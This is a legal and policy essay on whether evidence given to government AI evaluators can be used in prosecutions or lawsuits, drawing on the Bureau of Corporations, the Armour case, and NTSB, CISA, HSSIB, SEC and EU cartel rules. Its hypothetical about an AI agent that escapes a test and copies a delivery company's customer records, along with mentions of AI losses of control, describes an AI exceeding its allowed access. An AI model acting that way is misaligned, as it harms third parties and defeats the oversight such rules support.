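Whether a company must hand over its model's weights would probably depend on proportionality. The Commission's implementing regulation allows access to weights, but it also lets the Commission insist on remote access that is fast and private enough for its tests. Testing on the company's servers can then be nearly as good as having a copy, and the better remote access gets, the harder it is to justify requiring one.

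The rights of defence, such as seeing the Commission's file, mostly help once the Commission is considering a penalty and are less useful when a request first arrives. A company that received a subpoena like the one in *Oklahoma Press* could refuse to comply until a judge had ruled, but a developer that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine if the courts later find that the request was lawful.

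## The Bureau of Corporations, 1903 to 1915

For 12 years, the United States had an agency with a broad legal power to demand company records, though it preferred to ask for them. The Bureau of Corporations could investigate almost any large American company and report what it found, but it could not set prices, forbid mergers or fine anyone. It is the closest historical counterpart to AISI and CAISI, although neither of those can issue a subpoena.

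### Why Roosevelt wanted publicity

The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed combinations in restraint of trade, but when Theodore Roosevelt became president in 1901 it was unclear whether the law covered mergers. In 1895 the Supreme Court had let the sugar trust keep four refineries that gave it 98% of the national market, reasoning that manufacturing was separate from commerce. Between 1898 and 1902, at least 303 firms a year disappeared through mergers (Winerman 2003, *The Origins of the FTC*).

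Roosevelt thought big companies were efficient and did not want to undo these mergers, but he objected to how some of the companies behaved. In 1900 he compared attempts to reverse concentration to "the medieval bull against the comet". According to Fishbein's *Records Management in the Bureau of Corporations*, an 1897 inquiry by New York's legislature drew his attention to the malpractices of large firms and convinced him that publicity would curb them. A federal commission on industry recommended the same remedy in 1902.

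The theory was that many abuses depend on secrecy. A railway could hardly keep giving one oil company a hidden discount once rival refiners and their congressmen knew about it. Publicity would also give Congress facts before it wrote new rules, and supporters of SB 53 hope for the same today. The weakness of relying on publicity is that some companies can survive being disliked, especially if their customers have nowhere else to go.

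### What the 1903 Act allowed

Congress created the Bureau in February 1903, inside a new Department of Commerce and Labor. Its head, the Commissioner of Corporations, could investigate the "organization, conduct, and management" of any company that traded across state lines or abroad, except the railways and other carriers that the Interstate Commerce Commission supervised. He had the same powers as that commission to summon witnesses, put them under oath and demand documents. The Bureau's *Report of the Commissioner of Corporations* (1904) adds that he could require companies to file reports, but needed a federal court to enforce any demand.

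The Bureau interpreted its powers cautiously. It concluded that it could not compel evidence to enforce criminal laws, other than the penalties in its own statute. It also thought it could request information from insurers but not compel it, because the Supreme Court did not regard insurance as interstate commerce.

The original bill required the Bureau to publish its findings. As Nachmany recounts, Senator Knute Nelson, acting for Roosevelt, changed this in the committee that settled the final text. The Bureau would report to the president, who would decide how much to make public.

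The Bureau defended the rule by arguing that its inquiries reached into citizens' private affairs, so someone had to sift the results to give Congress what it needed to legislate and the public as much as private rights allowed. Any office that reads trade secrets needs to sift its findings in this way. But Congress could have given the task to the Commissioner, with a rule about what to withhold. Because the president had it instead, a politician could expose one company and spare another, and outsiders could not check what he had left out.

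### Staff, budget and methods

The Bureau had one employee in February 1903 and 31 by December. It spent $81,703 up to the end of June 1904, and Congress gave it $156,220 for the following year. It soon asked Congress for 50 percent more and asked it to stop dividing the money in advance among agents, lawyers and examiners, since one inquiry might need mostly lawyers and the next mostly economists.

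The first Commissioner, James Garfield, was a friend of Roosevelt's and the son of an earlier president. He and his two senior aides were lawyers under 40. Fishbein, who worked at the National Archives, thinks their filing system was among the best in the government. It included a rule against taking official papers on field trips, which probably reassured companies that had given the Bureau their own papers.

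In its first year, the Bureau's agents visited 25 states and territories and copied the public records of more than a thousand corporations, so that its later questions would be well informed. It did not question the companies it was studying until that year was over, and it then approached them openly. A company could voluntarily provide information the government had a right to, or be compelled to. The Bureau promised not to use detective work to get information the government had no right to.

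Some companies objected to questions about their production costs. The Bureau replied that Congress needed those figures to set tariffs, but did not take the dispute to court. In 1914 a writer quoted by Nachmany observed that the Bureau had never used its compulsory powers forcefully enough to provoke a test of them.

The 1904 report says the Bureau's policy was to "cooperate with, not antagonize, the business world", and that its immediate aim was new legislation, "not the institution of criminal prosecutions". Roosevelt repeated this in his annual message to Congress that year, which JD Supra quotes, and said the Bureau had gained the confidence and cooperation of legitimate business. But Winerman points out that the same report also said the Bureau would give the president any evidence of lawbreaking. Companies therefore had reason to ask how he would use it.

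### The petroleum report

The Bureau's best-known success was its 1906 report on the transport of petroleum. The report found that railway rebates, or secret discounts for favoured shippers, were still common in the oil trade even though they were illegal. Congress included a change in the law that the Bureau recommended in that year's Hepburn Act.

In a centenary statement, the FTC (2003) also credits the Bureau's work on the oil industry with helping the government's case against Standard Oil, which dominated American refining. The Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911. Neither source is independent, since the FTC is the Bureau's successor and Winerman was an FTC lawyer, but the effect on the Hepburn Act is well established.

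The Bureau's evidence was easier to use in this case because the government was suing to break up a company. Executives who had talked to the Bureau might claim immunity from punishment, but that would not stop a court from dissolving the company. In the beef case, the government wanted to convict the executives too.

### The beef inquiry

In March 1904 the House of Representatives asked the department to find out why cattle prices were low, how they compared with beef prices, and whether a combination of companies was responsible. Garfield's deputy, Herbert Knox Smith, doubted that the resolution was lawful. He also hesitated because the Justice Department was already investigating the meat packers and had won an injunction against them. The secretary of commerce and labor told the Bureau to go ahead.

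Garfield went to Chicago on 13 April and had two bankers introduce him to the packers. The statement of facts in *United States v. Armour & Co* (N.D. Ill. 1906) describes the meetings in detail. When Garfield began to show the Armour companies' lawyer the statute that gave him his powers, the lawyer said this was unnecessary because his clients already knew the law. Garfield asked for access to their books. He said that his Bureau had no connection with the Justice Department and was gathering facts so that Congress could legislate. The packers bargained over how much to show him, and then let his agents in.

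The Bureau's published report was dry and drew wide criticism. The Justice Department wanted the underlying evidence, but Garfield refused because he had promised the packers that the government would not use it to prosecute them. The department kept asking, and Roosevelt ordered him to comply. In July 1905 a grand jury indicted the companies and several executives for conspiring to restrain trade.

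### The ruling in *Armour*

The packers argued that they could not be prosecuted because they had given the Bureau evidence on the same subject. The trial judge, Humphrey (1906), heard witnesses on how the Bureau had obtained the evidence and ruled on 21 March, without considering whether the packers were guilty.

He denied the companies immunity because the Supreme Court had held nine days earlier, in *Hale v. Henkel*, that corporations had no privilege against self-incrimination.

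The executives had a better argument, which Humphrey accepted in several steps:

1. The 1903 Act gave the Bureau's witnesses the same immunity as witnesses before the Interstate Commerce Commission. Nobody could be prosecuted over any matter on which they had testified or produced evidence.
2. Congress had offered this immunity in exchange for the right to remain silent, so it had to be at least as broad as that right. Humphrey thought it was broader. It covered the whole matter, including evidence that was not incriminating, and a witness did not have to claim it.
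3. The immunity belonged to people who gave evidence under compulsion. Garfield had a legal right to demand the evidence and the packers had no legal right to refuse. They had therefore acted under compulsion, even though they had haggled.
4. It did not matter that Garfield had issued no subpoena. A subpoena only makes a witness appear, and these witnesses had already met him. An oath only secures the truth, and Garfield had been satisfied by the companies' original books.

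The government contended that a witness could gain immunity only by resisting until a subpoena arrived. Humphrey thought it absurd to treat a citizen who obstructed an official better than one who obeyed him. He added that Congress had mainly wanted information for new laws, and that people who were safe from prosecution would provide it more willingly.

This last argument has much in common with the modern case for testing by agreement. The ruling is weakest on the subpoena, because the 1903 Act gave immunity to people "who may be subpoenaed". Humphrey reasoned that a subpoena alone would not protect a witness who produced nothing, so the lack of one could not remove protection from a witness who produced a great deal. But the statute might have required both a subpoena and the production of evidence.

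The judge derived the executives' immunity from the statute, and the packers' lawyer told the court that Garfield had not promised it. Garfield had promised only that the government would not use the evidence in this way. Roosevelt's order broke that promise, and the court then gave the executives more protection than Garfield had offered.

### Congress responds

In a message to Congress on 18 April, which The American Presidency Project reproduces as *Special Message* (1906), Roosevelt called the result "a miscarriage of justice". He had good reason to object to its scope, because if questioning an executive was enough to prevent a prosecution, the Bureau could ruin a case that the Justice Department had built entirely on its own evidence. He asked Congress to clarify the immunity and to let the government appeal on questions of law in criminal cases. The packers' acquittal was final because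 the judge had directed it after hearing testimony.

On 30 June the U.S. Congress passed *An Act Defining the right of immunity of witnesses* (1906), which limited immunity to natural persons who testified or produced evidence under oath in response to a subpoena. Justice Goldberg (1964), in *United States v. Welden*, explained that Congress wanted to stop people who expected an indictment from protecting themselves by volunteering unsworn statements. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier described *Armour* in similar terms. But Humphrey had in fact excluded people who came forward unasked, though an executive with a good lawyer could probably have arranged for the government to request the information.

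The 1906 statute helped prosecutors but undermined the Bureau's informal methods. Executives who opened their books voluntarily were now protected from prosecution only if they had waited for a subpoena and taken an oath. A prudent lawyer would therefore have advised clients to insist on the formal procedure that Garfield had tried to avoid. Prosecutors also had a new reason to watch the Bureau, since they might be unable to charge executives it had questioned under oath.

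It is hard to tell how much this hampered the Bureau. It went on to study tobacco, steel, lumber and other industries, and Winerman considers its later reports more successful than the one on beef. In 1970 Congress repealed the 1903 and 1906 immunity provisions, according to OpenJurist.

### Gentlemen's agreements

Some companies found a safer arrangement than relying on the Bureau's assurances. In 1905, the year of the packers' indictment, Garfield arranged a meeting between Roosevelt and Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel, a company that the banker J. P. Morgan had put together. They reached what Winerman calls a "gentlemen's agreement", under which the company would cooperate and the government would give it a chance to correct any problems before going to court. Roosevelt later extended the arrangement to International Harvester, another Morgan company. Nachmany describes it as access to internal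 documents in return for delayed antitrust enforcement.

In 1907 the attorney general considered suing International Harvester. Smith, by then the Commissioner, saw a "practical question", because Morgan's companies supported the administration's policy. Roosevelt met Smith and one of Morgan's partners, then told the attorney general to meet them too and not to sue without the president's approval.

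Roosevelt tried to put something similar into law in 1908. His bill would have let companies register with the Bureau and submit their contracts to it. Existing arrangements would have become immune from challenge after a year. The bill met strong opposition and he soon dropped it. Without a statute, the companies' protection depended on who was president. Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, sued U.S. Steel in 1911, and the government's handling of International Harvester became an issue in the 1912 election.

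### Fact-finder or shield

In its statement, the FTC credits the Bureau with "a legacy of respected reports", and Winerman also praises its studies. Some contemporaries were less impressed, and one wrote in 1915 that it "could do little" because it could not correct anything and its powers of inquiry were too limited. Nachmany agrees that it rarely used its power in public, but thinks it did a good deal behind the scenes.

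The charge that the Bureau shielded favoured firms rests mainly on the Morgan agreements. Defenders can reply that U.S. Steel behaved differently from other trusts, since it treated competitors gently, published informative accounts and often opened its records to the public. Roosevelt believed that the government was the senior partner in these arrangements. But U.S. Steel was partly trying to avoid an antitrust suit, and the 1907 order is hard to explain by good conduct alone, because Smith's reason for caution was the company's political support.

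The access that companies gave the Bureau led to both its reports and its favours. The president controlled publication and could restrain the attorney general, so he had two things to offer a company that cooperated. The petroleum inquiry suggests that the Bureau did well when its findings went to Congress and the public, but its work is much harder to defend where the findings stayed in the White House.

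### Absorption into the FTC

The Supreme Court's *Standard Oil* decision in 1911 held that the Sherman Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade. Critics feared that this left too much to judges, and in 1912 two of the three major parties called for a new commission. President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for one in January 1914. The House passed a bill for a commission that was little more than a larger Bureau. Wilson then backed a stronger version, and the Senate added a power to order companies to stop unfair methods of competition, though the commission would need a court to enforce its orders.

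The Senate committee also wanted to remove the work from a president's control. It argued that people would accept an independent commission's decisions more readily, because these would not be "open to the suspicion of partisan direction". Confidence in antitrust enforcement had suffered after Roosevelt's administration brought a case, Taft's dropped it and Wilson's revived it.

The FTC took over the Bureau's power to investigate companies, demand their papers and require reports from them. Its section 6(b) orders derive from this power. The new law expressly provided for studies requested by Congress, which settled the kind of doubt Smith had raised about the beef resolution. It also let the commission publish its findings without the president choosing what to release.

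The Bureau closed in March 1915, and the FTC took over its staff and unfinished investigations. The Bureau's last Commissioner, Joseph Davies, became the FTC's first chairman. Francis Walker, a former deputy commissioner, became the FTC's first chief economist and stayed for 26 years.

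## Whether evidence given to an evaluator may be used against the firm

The Bureau of Corporations saw the meat packers' books after promising that the government would not use them in a prosecution, and in *Armour* the executives went free. If what people tell an AI evaluator cannot be used against them, they likewise have good reason to speak more freely, but the same rule may protect someone who broke the law.

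Legislatures have settled this question very differently for plane crashes, computer break-ins, hospital errors and fraud. The laws differ in whether they protect the company or its staff, and in whether they cover only what a company writes for the investigator or also copies of records it already had. They also differ in whether they keep the evidence out of damages suits alone or out of fines and criminal trials as well.

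### Reports barred from damages suits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of its accident reports in civil actions for damages over matters mentioned in them. The NTSB relies on airlines and manufacturers to help it investigate, and they would probably dispute every sentence of a report that could decide a large lawsuit.

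The bar applies to the board's own report, which contains its view of the probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes this from a factual report of what the investigators found, which the board does not object to lawyers using. A jury can therefore learn that a part had cracked, but not that the board blamed the crack for the crash. An expert cannot introduce the board's conclusions either. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge struck out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

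Defendants have the most to gain from the bar. In the Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report to support their claims, including those for punitive damages. United Airlines, whose jet had crashed, and General Electric, which had made the engine, asked the judge to exclude any reference to the report.

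Section 1154(b) does not mention criminal cases, so prosecutors can try to use a report under the ordinary rules of evidence. The next section of the code makes concealing or withholding part of a crashed aircraft a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. This combination would suit AI fairly well, because it would keep an evaluator's conclusions out of damages suits while making it a crime for a developer to delete its logs.

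The rule on cockpit recordings might suit logs that contain working attacks on other people's software. A court can give a party a recording that the NTSB has not published if the party could not get a fair trial without it. The court must then limit the recording's use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

Railways have broader protection. Another section of title 49, *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, keeps the accident reports that railways themselves file out of damages suits. A developer's incident report is more like these than like an NTSB report.

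A rule that limits the use of some NIST reports in court doesn't cover AI evaluations by CAISI, which is part of NIST. Section 281a of title 15 lets NIST investigate why structures used by the general public have failed, and bars the use of the resulting reports in suits for damages. In 2002 Congress extended the bar to reports under the National Construction Safety Team Act. It covers only reports from these two kinds of investigation.

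Congress could extend the bar to CAISI by adding one clause, as it did for construction teams. The bar would still cover only lawsuits for damages. A state that sued a developer for civil penalties and a change in its practices, as California did, could argue that the bar did not apply.

### Protected reports and unprotected subpoenas

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies that report computer break-ins more protection than those that do not. Companies it covers must report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Courts and regulators may not accept the report as evidence, and people suing the company cannot obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The same protection covers drafts and messages that the company created solely to prepare the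 report. The company's other records, including logs of the break-in, remain as available as before.

Regulators may not use information they got solely from a company's incident reports to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to take action against the company, unless they let companies file those reports in place of reporting to them. Federal officials may still use a report for certain listed purposes, including prosecuting an offence "arising out of" the incident. That wording does not exclude prosecuting the company, though Congress presumably had the hackers in mind.

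A company that fails to report loses this protection in stages:

1. CISA asks the company what happened. The law treats the answer as if it were a report and protects it in the same way.
2. If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this decision.
3. If the company's response to the subpoena suggests grounds for a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, the director may pass the information to the attorney general or a regulator, who may use it.

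This gives companies a strong reason to answer the first request. But the threat works only if CISA can find out about unreported incidents. Hackers often reveal a breach by demanding a ransom or selling what they stole, but an escaped AI agent may leave traces only in the developer's logs and on the servers of a victim that has not noticed.

The FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives does not restrict the use of developers' incident reports in court. A developer's lawyers would therefore write each report with a future lawsuit in mind.

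### Protected unless a judge decides otherwise

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents in health care to make patients safer. Its final reports may not assess blame or legal liability. The *Health and Care Act 2022* forbids it to disclose "protected material", which includes any information, document or equipment that it holds for its investigations and that relates to a safety incident. The aim is to give staff a "safe space" in which to admit mistakes.

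HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists exceptions to the ban for disclosures about safety risks, for the purposes of investigations, and relating to the investigation or prosecution of offences. Anyone can also apply to the High Court for disclosure. A judge may order it only if the interests of justice outweigh both the harm of deterring people from giving information and the resulting harm to improvements in patient safety. HSSIB's reports are also inadmissible in civil proceedings unless the High Court permits their use, according to Deka Chambers' *News Analysis* (2022).

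A judge can distinguish a trivial request from one on which a family's case depends, which an outright ban cannot do. But a nurse has to decide whether to be frank long before any judge considers the request. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) discusses a case from about the time HSSIB began work, in which a court ordered disclosure of midwives' evidence. The firm thinks the judge was swayed because the claim depended on a factual dispute that the midwives' accounts were likely to settle. That would be true of many cases in which somebody wants such evidence, so if judges reasoned the same way under the 2022 Act, the safe space would not protect evidence very well.

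Protecting evidence given to investigators can disadvantage patients. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, written by a lawyer whose client had asked for the investigators' documents just before the Act became law, says the client had an arguable right to see them. The Act then put the documents under what the lawyer calls a "cloak of secrecy".

### The SEC's open door

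The SEC can bring only civil cases itself, but it often shares its files with prosecutors at the Justice Department. When it asks people for evidence, it gives them a standard notice, Form 1662, which warns that prosecutors may use what they provide.

The Supreme Court set limits on such sharing in *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The Food and Drug Administration had sued to seize a company's products and sent the company written questions. A vice-president answered them, and a jury later convicted him and the company's president of crimes involving the same products. The court let the convictions stand, partly because the vice-president could have claimed his privilege against self-incrimination but did not. According to Troutman's *Parallel Investigations*, the main limit that courts have taken from the case is that the government may run civil and criminal inquiries side by side unless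 it brings the civil one solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. The court also suggested that it might have decided differently if the government had not told the defendants it was considering criminal charges.

Lower courts then disagreed about how open the government had to be. In 2005 a federal judge in Alabama suppressed testimony that Richard Scrushy, the former head of the health-care company HealthSouth, had given to the SEC. In 2006 a judge in Oregon dismissed all charges against former executives of FLIR Systems, which made infrared cameras, because the SEC had helped conceal the prosecutors' involvement. According to the law firm Willkie (2008), both judges thought that when an SEC investigation effectively merges with a criminal one, the SEC must tell witnesses about the criminal investigation and cannot rely on its standard form.

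In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), the Ninth Circuit reversed the Oregon decision, holding that the form had given the executives enough notice and that the government did not have to conduct its criminal investigation openly. Nobody appealed the Alabama ruling, so trial judges elsewhere can still choose to follow it.

Under the reasoning in *Stringer*, an AI evaluator could send evidence to prosecutors as long as it had warned the company in general terms at the start. But if an official assured a developer that its logs would never reach a prosecutor, and then sent them to one, the government might lose the case much as it did in *Armour*.

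If evidence given to an evaluator can be used in enforcement, the evaluator will probably lose more information from interviews than from documents. ACC (2008), an association of company lawyers, notes that employees can claim the Fifth Amendment privilege but companies cannot. Engineers who could explain a developer's logs would be wise to consult a lawyer before speaking to the evaluator, and many lawyers would tell them to say nothing.

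### Compelled answers

In Europe, human-rights law restricts how prosecutors can use answers that the state has compelled people to give. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over a rival drinks company, Distillers, in 1986. Government inspectors questioned him about an unlawful scheme to support Guinness's share price during the bid, and he could have been jailed for refusing to answer. At his trial, prosecutors spent three days reading transcripts of the interviews to the jury, which convicted him.

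In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights held, by 16 votes to 4, that Saunders's trial was unfair because the prosecution had used answers he was legally compelled to give to inspectors. The court rejected the government's argument that the complexity of corporate fraud and the public interest in punishing it justified this. It reached this conclusion even though Saunders had not confessed to anything, because prosecutors can use an innocent-sounding answer to contradict a defendant's later evidence and damage their credibility.

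The court accepted that inspectors could compel answers for their own purposes. Prosecutors could still use compelled material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or a blood sample. Britain changed its law in 1999 so that prosecutors generally cannot rely on a defendant's compelled answers, except on charges such as lying in those answers.

AISI cannot compel anyone to answer questions, so the ruling does not affect it now. The ruling would affect the regulator that British MPs have proposed if Parliament let it compel engineers to answer. Prosecutors generally could not use an engineer's answers about a test against that engineer at a criminal trial, but they could use the test's logs.

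American law goes further. To compel a witness to give up the privilege, the government must grant immunity that covers the answers and any evidence found by using them. Prosecutors must then prove that their evidence came from somewhere else, which can be very hard. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Committees that question AI executives in 2027 could cause the same problem if they grant immunity to get answers.

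Davis describes a line of cases in which courts held that people could not claim the privilege for records the law required them to keep, because such records were "quasi-public". If a statute required researchers to log every test, they probably could not use the privilege to withhold the log.

### Confessions by cartels

The European Union has to encourage companies to confess while preserving their victims' right to sue. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the European Commission can escape a fine, but its customers can still sue for their losses, and the confession would be excellent evidence. In the *Pfleiderer* case in 2011, a German company that had bought from a cartel asked to see confessions in the German competition authority's file. The Court of Justice left national judges to decide such requests case by case, so companies considering a confession could not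 be sure whether it would be disclosed.

A 2014 directive on damages claims replaced that test with a fixed rule. National courts may never order a company or a competition authority to disclose a confession made under a leniency programme. They can still order disclosure of emails, price lists and other records that existed before the confession, even if copies are in the authority's file. The directive also makes a national authority's final finding of a breach binding when victims sue in that country, so they do not have to prove the cartel again.

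This may be the best model for a developer that reports its own misconduct, because it benefits both the developer and the victims. But it depends on an authority that investigates and makes findings. An evaluator that only tests models could offer developers secrecy but could not give victims a finding to rely on.

The EU's procedure for general-purpose AI models has no comparable shield. The European Commission may use confidential information where necessary to prove an infringement. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings is treated as agreeing that the company under investigation may see them, subject to the usual protection for secrets. That company can use what it learns from the file only in those proceedings or related ones under the AI Act. This stops it from using a rival's papers in an unrelated lawsuit, but does not protect a developer that volunteers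 evidence against itself.

### An escape that the developer misreported

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and spends six hours on a delivery company's servers, where it copies customer records. The developer files an incident report with a government evaluator, stating that its safeguards stopped the agent before it left the test environment. Weeks later, while testing the developer's next model, the evaluator's staff find the original log of the incident. An engineer tells them that a manager had read the log before the developer filed its report. The evaluator then writes its own report.

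The table applies each of the four American and English rules as if the legislature had written that rule for this evaluator. It assumes that the prosecutor can subpoena the developer and that the delivery company can sue the developer.

| Rule | Prosecutor | Delivery company | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents | Can use the log, the engineer's account and both reports, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence | Can get the log, the engineer's testimony and the developer's report, but cannot use the evaluator's report | Must exclude the evaluator's report from the damages suit |
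| Cyber incidents | Can subpoena the log and question the engineer; gets a referral from the evaluator only after it has had to subpoena the developer | Can get the log and the engineer's testimony, but not the developer's report | Must exclude the developer's report and anything created solely to prepare it |
| English health care | Can seek the log from the developer; needs the exception for offences or a High Court order to see the evaluator's file | Can seek the log from the developer; needs a High Court order to see the evaluator's file | High Court weighs justice against candour and safety |
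| SEC | Can have the evaluator's whole file | Can get the log and the engineer's testimony, but has no automatic right to the evaluator's file | Can exclude evidence if the evaluator acted solely for the prosecutor or deceived the witnesses |

The delivery company could obtain the log under every rule, because the log existed before anyone thought of reporting the escape. Its main difficulty is that it may not know it has grounds to sue. Under the air-accident rule it would probably find out, since the NTSB publishes its reports. Under the English rule the evaluator's staff could not simply tell the company. The safety exception covers a "serious and continuing" risk, and the agent may have left the company's systems by then. Any law that gives an evaluator this much secrecy should also require it to tell people when an agent has entered their systems.

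The cyber-incident rule has a different problem when the developer's report is false. The 2022 law keeps incident reports out of "any trial". Read literally, this would prevent prosecutors from showing a jury the false statement that the developer was charged with making. Judges might refuse to read it that way, but a legislature that copies the rule should add an exception for false reports, as Britain did for compelled answers after *Saunders*.

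The SEC's rule exposes the engineer most, because everything said to the evaluator can go to a prosecutor. Under it, a cautious engineer might not have mentioned the manager. The evaluator would then have a log that contradicted the company's report, but no evidence that anyone had lied. Under the English rule, the engineer might have spoken more readily, and the prosecutor might have had to ask a judge for the engineer's account.

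A reasonable compromise would bar use of the engineer's statement against the engineer, but allow it against the manager or the company. The rule in *Saunders* is already roughly this for compelled answers. The engineer would still fear being fired, because the compromise protects only against prosecution, and whistleblower laws such as SB 53 cover firing only in part.

### What is known about candour

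The case for shielding evidence assumes that people disclose more when what they say cannot be used against them, and other industries have tested this a little. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to a 2004 guide by an international working group on aviation safety. Mistakes cannot have risen 65-fold, so most of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report. But the new law also made reporting compulsory, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the protection alone.

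Cartels provide some evidence that companies disclose more when offered amnesty. In 1993 the US Justice Department made amnesty automatic for the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. The department says applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Those companies wanted to avoid prosecution and to confess before their partners did. An AI developer that hides a model's escape has no such partner who might confess first, though its employees might report it.

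Companies and witnesses continue to give the SEC large amounts of evidence, although its standard form warns them that prosecutors may see it. Many have little choice, since the SEC can subpoena them, and others hope for lighter treatment. Protecting firms from having their evidence used against them probably matters most for an evaluator such as AISI or CAISI, which depends entirely on firms' consent.

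The evidence on what leads AI companies to disclose more is only anecdotal. OpenAI told METR about embarrassing internal incidents under a non-disclosure agreement, which suggests that secrecy encourages disclosure. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more losses of control than it had reported publicly, which suggests that legal pressure does too. Neither case shows what OpenAI would have disclosed under different rules.

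To test whether a rule against using reports in court makes companies report a larger share of escapes, an evaluator would need an independent count to compare with the companies' reports. The number of reports alone would not be enough, because escapes may be rising anyway as companies run more agents. The evaluator could read the raw logs from a random sample of a developer's test runs, count the escapes and check how many the developer had reported. Repeating this after the rule was adopted could show whether the reported share had changed. The study would include only a few companies, but OpenAI alone has apparently had dozens of incidents, so there may be enough to count.

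The same study would also have to record any harm the protection did. Prosecutors and injured companies could report how often a judge excluded evidence under the rule and whether they could prove the same facts from the company's own records. If those records were usually enough, protecting incident reports would do victims very little harm. If cases regularly failed because the only proof was in a protected interview, a legislature would have good reason to narrow the protection.

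## What legislatures and the public may learn

Most AI tests will never lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, who can read their results depends on a criminal statute about trade secrets, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and who is asking, not on the rules of evidence. A committee chair can get far more than a journalist. Officials can also publish findings that nobody has requested. CAISI did so until June 2026, when the White House told it to stop.

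### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine and up to a year in prison. Companies cannot sue under the act, but under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) they can ask a judge to stop an agency from releasing information the act protects. A CAISI scientist would therefore need the developer's consent or a law permitting disclosure to describe the inner workings of an unreleased model.

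FOIA lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. For 45 years, courts generally let agencies use this exemption only if release would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make such information harder for the government to get.

The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association objected. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

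A developer's weights and internal test results easily meet this test, especially if CAISI's agreements promise confidentiality. A 2016 amendment to FOIA helps requesters a little. An agency may now withhold a record only if it foresees some harm from release, and it must hand over any part that it can reasonably separate from the rest. Lower courts disagree about whether the loss of secrecy is itself enough harm.

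Exemption 4 is harder to apply to information that CAISI produces itself. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans, partly because the Fed had generated those details by deciding to lend and had not obtained them from the banks. By that reasoning, CAISI could not use the exemption to withhold a score it had measured, unless the score revealed information the developer had supplied.

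Another statute lets a federal laboratory that works with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement withhold the results from people who request them. It can do so for up to five years, if the results would have been confidential had the company supplied them. NIST lists an agreement of this kind between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit. If agreements with developers took the same form, CAISI could keep its scores secret until the models were obsolete.

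FOIA has so far done little for people who want to read the government's rules for testing AI models. In August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, along with its legal basis. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

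The framework is seven pages long. Officials withheld it under the exemptions for classified information, for material that another statute protects, and for internal deliberations. The claim that it is classified is surprising, because a White House official had told reporters that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) had also argued that the June executive order classified only the benchmarking method. The exemption for deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, but officials had briefed companies on a finished policy. A judge may still find classified detail in the text. But officials did not cite Exemption 4 for the framework, so the secrecy seems to protect the government's plans more than any company's secrets.

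### What a committee can obtain and publish

By its own terms, FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so CAISI could not cite Exemption 4 to refuse a committee. The Trade Secrets Act does not seem to justify a refusal either. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the FTC give a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's confidential estimates of natural gas reserves, presuming that committees handle such material responsibly. Committees can also subpoena developers, but an agency may hold results that the developer has never seen, such as those from classified tests.

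The Justice Department gives this special access only to committees, acting through their chairs, and treats other members much like anyone else who files a request. The minority party can still use a 1928 law that requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce that law.

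Even a committee chair may fail to get an agency's documents, because the president can claim executive privilege. Officials who withhold papers on the president's orders run little risk of prosecution. The House voted to hold three attorneys general in contempt between 2012 and 2024, and the Justice Department prosecuted none of them. Most such disputes end in negotiation, in which Congress can threaten the agency's budget. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees would automatically receive copies of emergency orders, which would avoid some of this bargaining.

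Once a congressional committee has a developer's documents, little in law prevents it from publishing them. The Constitution protects members from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected what he did at the meeting, but not his arrangement with a private publisher. A developer whose secrets appeared in a hearing record would have almost no legal remedy.

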